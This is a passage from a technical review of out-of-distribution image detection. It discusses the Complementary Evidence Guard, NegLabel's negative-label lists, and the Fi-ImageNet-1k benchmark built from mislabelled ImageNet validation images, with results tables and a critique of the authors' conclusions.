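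The claim that no detector is safe is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Most of the 17 datasets share one pool of OOD images, taken from OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets, and nobody removed the images that show an ID class. This is a serious problem when the ID classes are everyday objects drawn as sketches or infographics. De la Jara and colleagues describe these comparisons as stress tests, not strict tests for new classes. On the five datasets that have their own OpenOOD test sets, MaxLogit never accepted more than 75% of OOD images, and GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also looks at parts of the image, never accepted more than 68%. The other five detectors still exceeded 80% at least once. The perfect Mahalanobis scores are also suspect because telling satellite tiles or digits from photographs is the kind of easy dataset pair that Ahmed and Courville criticised in 2019.

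As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues propose combining the evidence. Their method, the Complementary Evidence Guard, ranks an image against 1,000 unlabelled ID images on the original detector's score, on level and on sharpness, and keeps the lowest of the three ranks:

$$G(x) = \min\{U_{\text{detector}}(x),\, U_{\text{level}}(x),\, U_{\text{sharpness}}(x)\}.$$

An image must therefore look normal in all three respects. With CLIP, this lowered MCM's average FPR@95 on the five OpenOOD datasets from 42.6% to 30.5%. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of initial detector mattered much less.

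The guard did less for near-OOD images. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, it cut MCM's error rate from 31.9% to 16.0% on iNaturalist, but only from 79.9% to 72.0% on NINCO and from 88.7% to 85.5% on SSB-hard. A photograph of a lookalike species matches one class strongly and distinctly, so the guard does not detect it. Across three detectors, nine models and five datasets, the guard improved 76 of the 135 results and worsened 55.

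### When a list of other words helps

NegLabel has a third source of evidence, a list of negative labels. The list makes it 13.1 points better than MCM on ImageNet-1K but 38.4 points worse on MNIST. The list barely changes between datasets, even though NegLabel searches WordNet again for each set of ID names. De la Jara and colleagues found that 89.5% to 93.0% of the words selected for other datasets were also on the ImageNet list. They conclude that WordNet's vocabulary surrounds ImageNet's classes well but provides much weaker evidence on other datasets.

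I would put it differently for MNIST, whose OOD images include clothes, animals and scenes, all of which WordNet has words for.

 

The weakness is more likely on the ID side, because NegLabel also needs each ID image to fit its own class name better than it fits thousands of other words. CLIP classified only 38% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly.

As a made-up example, suppose a photograph of a beagle is 0.13 more similar to "beagle" than to each of 10,000 listed words. At a temperature of 0.01, the listed words together contribute $10{,}000 \times e^{-13} \approx 0.02$ for every 1 from "beagle", so the ID share is 98%. If a handwritten seven is only 0.07 more similar to "seven" than to each listed word, the words contribute $10{,}000 \times e^{-7} \approx 9$, and the ID share drops to 10%, which makes this ID image hard to tell from an OOD one.

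NegLabel beat MCM on 14 of the 17 datasets. The three exceptions were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, which have tiny images and their own OOD test sets. It is unclear from the experiment which difference matters more.

### Building a test set from ImageNet's own errors

Every OOD set for ImageNet described so far uses images from outside the photographs of its 1,000 classes. To avoid any difference in source, Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD images among those photographs. Some ImageNet validation images are mislabelled, and a few of those show something that none of the 1,000 classes covers. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

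The starting point was ReImageNet, a 2026 project in which experts relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators who knew the full class list then judged each of these images independently. They used a description from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and the classes that people often confuse with the original one. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and saw no ImageNet object in it. Matching verdicts became final. A third annotator joined the first two to discuss the disagreements, and they set aside any image on which the three did not all agree.

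| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Accepted as OOD | Found to show an ImageNet class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row shows how difficult the labelling is. The new team found an ImageNet class in 42% of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had labelled as showing none. The new labels rest on more evidence, but a third group of experts might well overturn some of them too.

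The 655 accepted images form Fi-ImageNet-1k and show 522 different things. The annotators marked 358 of the images (55%) as fine-grained, meaning the object is a close relative of the class on its original label. For example, a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, is labelled "weasel", and a diesel locomotive is labelled "electric locomotive". The other images are more loosely related to their labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

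### Results on the mislabelled images

Rozumnyi and colleagues paired eight supervised networks with 21 detectors. Even the best combination, DINOv3-7B with Relative Mahalanobis++, accepted 64.4% of the test's OOD images when it accepted 95% of ID images. EVA02-L accepted 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Adding 22 more classifiers did not improve on the best result.

The gains from better networks also shrink as the test images get closer to ImageNet's classes. The table compares a ResNet-50 with EVA02-L on test sets with few or no ID images, using the best detector for each.

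| Test set | ResNet-50 AUROC | EVA02-L AUROC | Gain in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 93.8% | 99.8% | 1.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 91.9% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| NINCO | 86.5% | 96.7% | 1.0 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.2% | 84.2% | 0.5 |

The benchmark is difficult partly because the people who built ImageNet had already checked its images and accepted the wrong labels. The training images went through the same process and probably contain similar mistakes. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" would be following its training if it called another tayra a weasel, but the benchmark would count that as an error. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

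The fine-grained images explain only part of the difficulty. With MCM, eight vision-language models accepted an average of 83.1% of them, but also 75.6% of the other mislabelled images.

With 655 images, the error rates have a standard error of just under two points. That is small compared with the difference from the NINCO results, but the two best detectors on each network differ by at most 2.6 points, so the benchmark cannot rank the leading detectors reliably. The paper is a preprint, and Rozumnyi and colleagues planned to release the dataset only after a venue accepted the paper. The photographs are public as part of ImageNet, but other researchers cannot check the labels or repeat the tests until the list of 655 is released.

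The claim that Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest ImageNet test also depends on the metric. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 83.3% on the older ImageNet-1K-OOD, which makes the older set slightly harder. By FPR@95, the older set was much easier, at 48.2% against 65.0%. More of the mislabelled images in Fi-ImageNet-1k pass the FPR@95 threshold, but by a smaller margin. This margin can be estimated from both metrics, because subtracting AUROC from 100% gives the average share of ID images that look stranger to the detector than an OOD image does. On average, the OOD images that pass look more familiar than an estimated 23% or so of ID images on Fi-ImageNet-1k, against roughly 32% on the older set.

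Some images in the older set are very familiar because they show ImageNet classes. The 2023 audit found objects from those classes in 32% of its sample. On the 235 images left after cleaning, EVA02-L's AUROC rose to 91.3%, seven points above its score on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The cleaned sample is small, but the gap is large enough to support the claim that the mislabelled images are harder.

### Supplying the names of the unknown classes

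Vision-language models did no better than supervised networks when they had only the ID names. Their error rates ranged from 71.8% to 87.0% with the best detector for each model. NegLabel with its WordNet list averaged 74.6%. That list suits this test badly because it is unlikely to include names as close to an ID class as "tayra" is to "weasel".

Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each ImageNet class, such as related breeds or similar-looking machines, and removed any that were also ImageNet classes, leaving about 19,600 negative labels. The table shows the average FPR@95 of eight models with each list. The last column uses the true names of the OOD classes in the test set.

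| Test set | WordNet | Generated neighbours | Both lists | True OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |
| Textures | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

The generated neighbours do far worse than WordNet on the plants but far better on the mislabelled images, which are close to ImageNet's classes. Among methods that do not use the answers, Google's SigLIP2-g had the lowest error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, at 51.2% with both lists and 51.3% with the generated list alone.

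GPT-5.4 also wrote the descriptions that the annotators consulted when they named the OOD images, so its generated list may match the benchmark's labels better than it would match the names of other unknown objects. The annotators also left out everything they could not name, which favours detectors that work by naming things.

The last column shows the oracle experiment, in which NegLabel's list consists of the 522 correct names for the OOD images. The average error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k fell to 13.8%, and SigLIP2-g's to 6.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the word list is the bottleneck.

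The first half of that conclusion is well supported. A model that can tell a tayra from a weasel when given both names must have features that separate them, so missing features cannot be the main reason these models fail on this test. This applies to vision-language models with broad training, but not necessarily to the ResNet-50 used for most of OpenOOD's results.

The second half is less certain, because the oracle list differs from the generated one both in having the right names and in having almost no others. A list of 19,600 near neighbours gives every ordinary photograph of a weasel many more chances to match a wrong name, which pushes ID images towards the OOD side. There is some sign of this effect. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled ten rounds of generated names, the error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k stayed near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% with all of them,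 about 74 per class. On NINCO, longer lists kept helping.

So the 45-point gap between the generated list and the oracle combines the effects of missing names and superfluous ones. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 generated ones would separate the two effects. If the error rate stayed near 14%, better coverage would be enough. If it rose towards 50%, a detector would also need a way to choose which names to consider for each image.
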